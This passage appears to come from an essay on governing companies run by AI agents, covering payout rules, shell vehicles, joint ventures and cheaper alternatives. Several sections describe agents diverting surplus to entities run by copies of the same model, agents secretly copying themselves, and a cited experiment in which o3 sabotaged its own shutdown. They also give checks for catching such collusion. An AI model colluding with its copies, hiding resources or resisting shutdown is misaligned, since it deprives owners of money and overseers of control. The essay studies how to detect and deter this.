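A-corps would do less about chains of companies. Arbel and colleagues think agents are unlikely to create a new A-corp for every task, because registration and capital would cost money and too many companies would get in the way of the work. AT&T, they argue, has not set up millions of subsidiaries for the same reasons. They may be right about millions, but large groups already have hundreds of subsidiaries, and a single one is enough to shelter surplus.

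The design also leaves two ways to build a chain. A keyholder may give tokens to other A-corps, so one A-corp could run another's finances without owning any of it. If the owners have to be humans, an A-corp presumably could not own another A-corp, but it can hold property, so it could still buy shares in an ordinary company. Delaware's draft has the same gap. An A-corp's owners could close both routes in its charter by applying the credentials test to tokens and requiring a human signature before the A-corp bought control of any company.

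Arbel and colleagues also suggest that an owner might let agents spend some of the company's assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. They argue that an agent that can build up resources lawfully has less reason to break the law. Such a salary would be a retained resource that the owner had agreed to, much like the capital budgets that Brazilian shareholders approve. It would need a monetary limit, because an agent could otherwise claim that almost anything it kept was pay.

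### Two companies, one model

The hardest vehicle to catch is one with no legal tie to the firm. Suppose the consulting company has its own registered owner, bank account and machines. Its agent is a copy of the model that runs the firm, but the two share no keys and have never exchanged a message outside the contract. The firm still pays the company 80 for work worth 30.

A rule should count companies as one organization when the copies of the model running them want the same thing. Using the same model is not enough, because a popular model might run the firm, its bank and its main competitor. Arbel and colleagues give the example of twins, Anna and Betty, who are both happy if either gets what she wants, and conclude that the law has to treat them as a single agent. Fining Anna would not deter the twins, since she could give her money to Betty beforehand. By the same reasoning, the firm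 and the consulting company would be one organization if their agents did not care which company had the money.

A-corps are supposed to reveal this without anyone reading an agent's mind. An agent needs its company's money to pursue its goals, so it will share control only with agents that have the same goals. Arbel and colleagues reason similarly about an agent that secretly copies itself. The original can't use whatever money the copy spends, and a copy without a company is "effectively unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power. Neither argument works here, because an agent like Anna loses nothing when the money moves to its copy, and the consulting company already has a bank account.

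Evidence that models care about their copies is thin. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine hosted their only copy and that they would never run again if it shut down, the ones that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this to mean that at least some models extend self-interest to copies. But the warning may only have made the shutdown sound more serious, and the experiment did not involve money.

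The owners would therefore need checks that work whatever the agents' goals are. One is to send the firm's agent the same proposal from several suppliers, some of which run other models. If it agrees to pay 80 to a supplier that runs a copy of itself but bargains the others down to 35, the owners can stop the contract without determining why.

Another rule would bar the firm from deducting the payment from its payout base if the supplier earns most of its revenue from the firm and will not show what happened to the money. The firm had 130 before paying for the consulting, so it would owe its owners 104 but have only 50 in cash after paying the bill. An agent that wanted the firm to stay solvent would buy elsewhere. The rule is harsh on an honest small supplier with one big customer, which would have to open its books or lose the contract.

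Copies could also help each other without payment, and none of the five rules does much about that. The firm's agent might send its copy a useful program, for example, and the only trace would be in a log that someone had to read.

The consulting company might also have no human owner. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can usefully trace its acts to an accountable person or institution, and points out that the A-corp presupposes a traceable owner. Shruti Rajagopalan, an economist quoted by Pearson, suggests borrowing from the law of the sea. An unregistered agent would be like a ship without a flag, and any law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it. Pearson would start with companies that sell computing, but accepts that agents could get around this with privately owned hardware or stolen credentials, so it would mostly catch those that were already fairly law-abiding. A firm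 can apply the same policy itself by paying only suppliers that can name a registered human. That would stop payments to Bayern's memberless LLC, but not to one that had hired a person to act as its front.

### Partners, costs and lax jurisdictions

A wide perimeter could count money that belongs to someone else. Suppose the firm earns 50 itself and its agents run a joint venture that earns another 50 from outside customers. The firm owns 40 percent of the venture and a partner owns the other 60 percent, so the partner's share of the earnings is 30. With a payout rate of 80 percent, counting all 100 would make the firm pay out 80. Leaving out the partner's 30 reduces the base to 70 and the payout to 56.

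A firm could exploit the exception by giving a friend 60 percent of a vehicle, so the exception should apply only if the partner has invested its own money, can withdraw its share of the profits and can dismiss the agents. A real partner would want these terms anyway. Kopper would have failed the first condition because his side put up almost none of Chewco's money.

There is little evidence on what the rules would cost. Identity checks seem bearable, since 86 percent of the customers Companies House surveyed in Britain found them straightforward. A firm already needs a list of its credentials for its own security. Independent approval is probably the expensive part, because it takes the time of people who understand the business. If all five rules cost 2 a year out of the surplus of 100, they would be worth adopting once they stopped managers from moving more than 2. They would probably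 do so easily at a large firm with a payout rule. They are not worth adopting at a small firm whose single owner can withdraw the cash at will.

Strict rules can also push activity elsewhere. Pearson gives the example of an 80 percent capital requirement for American banks, which would send much of their lending to less regulated firms. A payout rule in a firm's own charter is less likely to have this effect, because it applies to a vehicle wherever the vehicle is registered. Recovering money from a foreign vehicle is harder, since a foreign court may see only a valid consulting contract. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognize one another's A-corps, as they do ordinary companies, and that the large economies will set the standard. The European registers are a discouraging precedent, since two-thirds of member states were late in carrying out the EU's own directive.

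Limited liability raises a more technical objection. Lenders to a subsidiary rely on its assets being separate, and a duty to send cash to the parent reduces what they can collect. The proposal partly answers this by counting only what remains after the vehicle's debts and by excusing payments that would leave the vehicle unable to pay its creditors. Counting a vehicle in the payout base also does not make the firm liable for the vehicle's debts. But courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts when the owners mix its assets with their own, as Arbel and colleagues note, and creditors could make that argument if an agent moved cash freely between entities. Each transfer should therefore be recorded as a dividend, refund or loan.

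### Simpler options

The owners could avoid most of the difficulty of counting vehicles by demanding a fixed sum, as lenders do in Jensen's account of debt, because nobody would then have to find the vehicles. The drawback is that managers would keep anything above that sum in a good year.

Combining a percentage with a fixed minimum may work better. Suppose the owners are due 80 percent of the base or 60, whichever is larger. Without the minimum, managers with a surplus of 100 could overpay a vehicle by the whole amount and owe the owners nothing. With it, they can control at most 40 if they are to pay the owners in full. But in a year with a surplus of 150, they could move 90 and still pay the 60. The minimum also has to be low enough for the firm to survive a bad year, which makes it less useful to owners of a business with volatile profits.

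The owners could also forbid the firm to form or buy any entity. The firm could then no longer keep profits in a subsidiary or fund a vehicle by buying its shares. It could still overpay a company that someone else set up. The ban also rules out joint ventures and the vehicles that isolate the risk of a power plant or a batch of car loans, but an online retailer run by agents probably needs neither. Its owners could start with the ban, a floor and independent approval of large contracts, then add the perimeter and the duty to pass money up when the business first needs a subsidiary.
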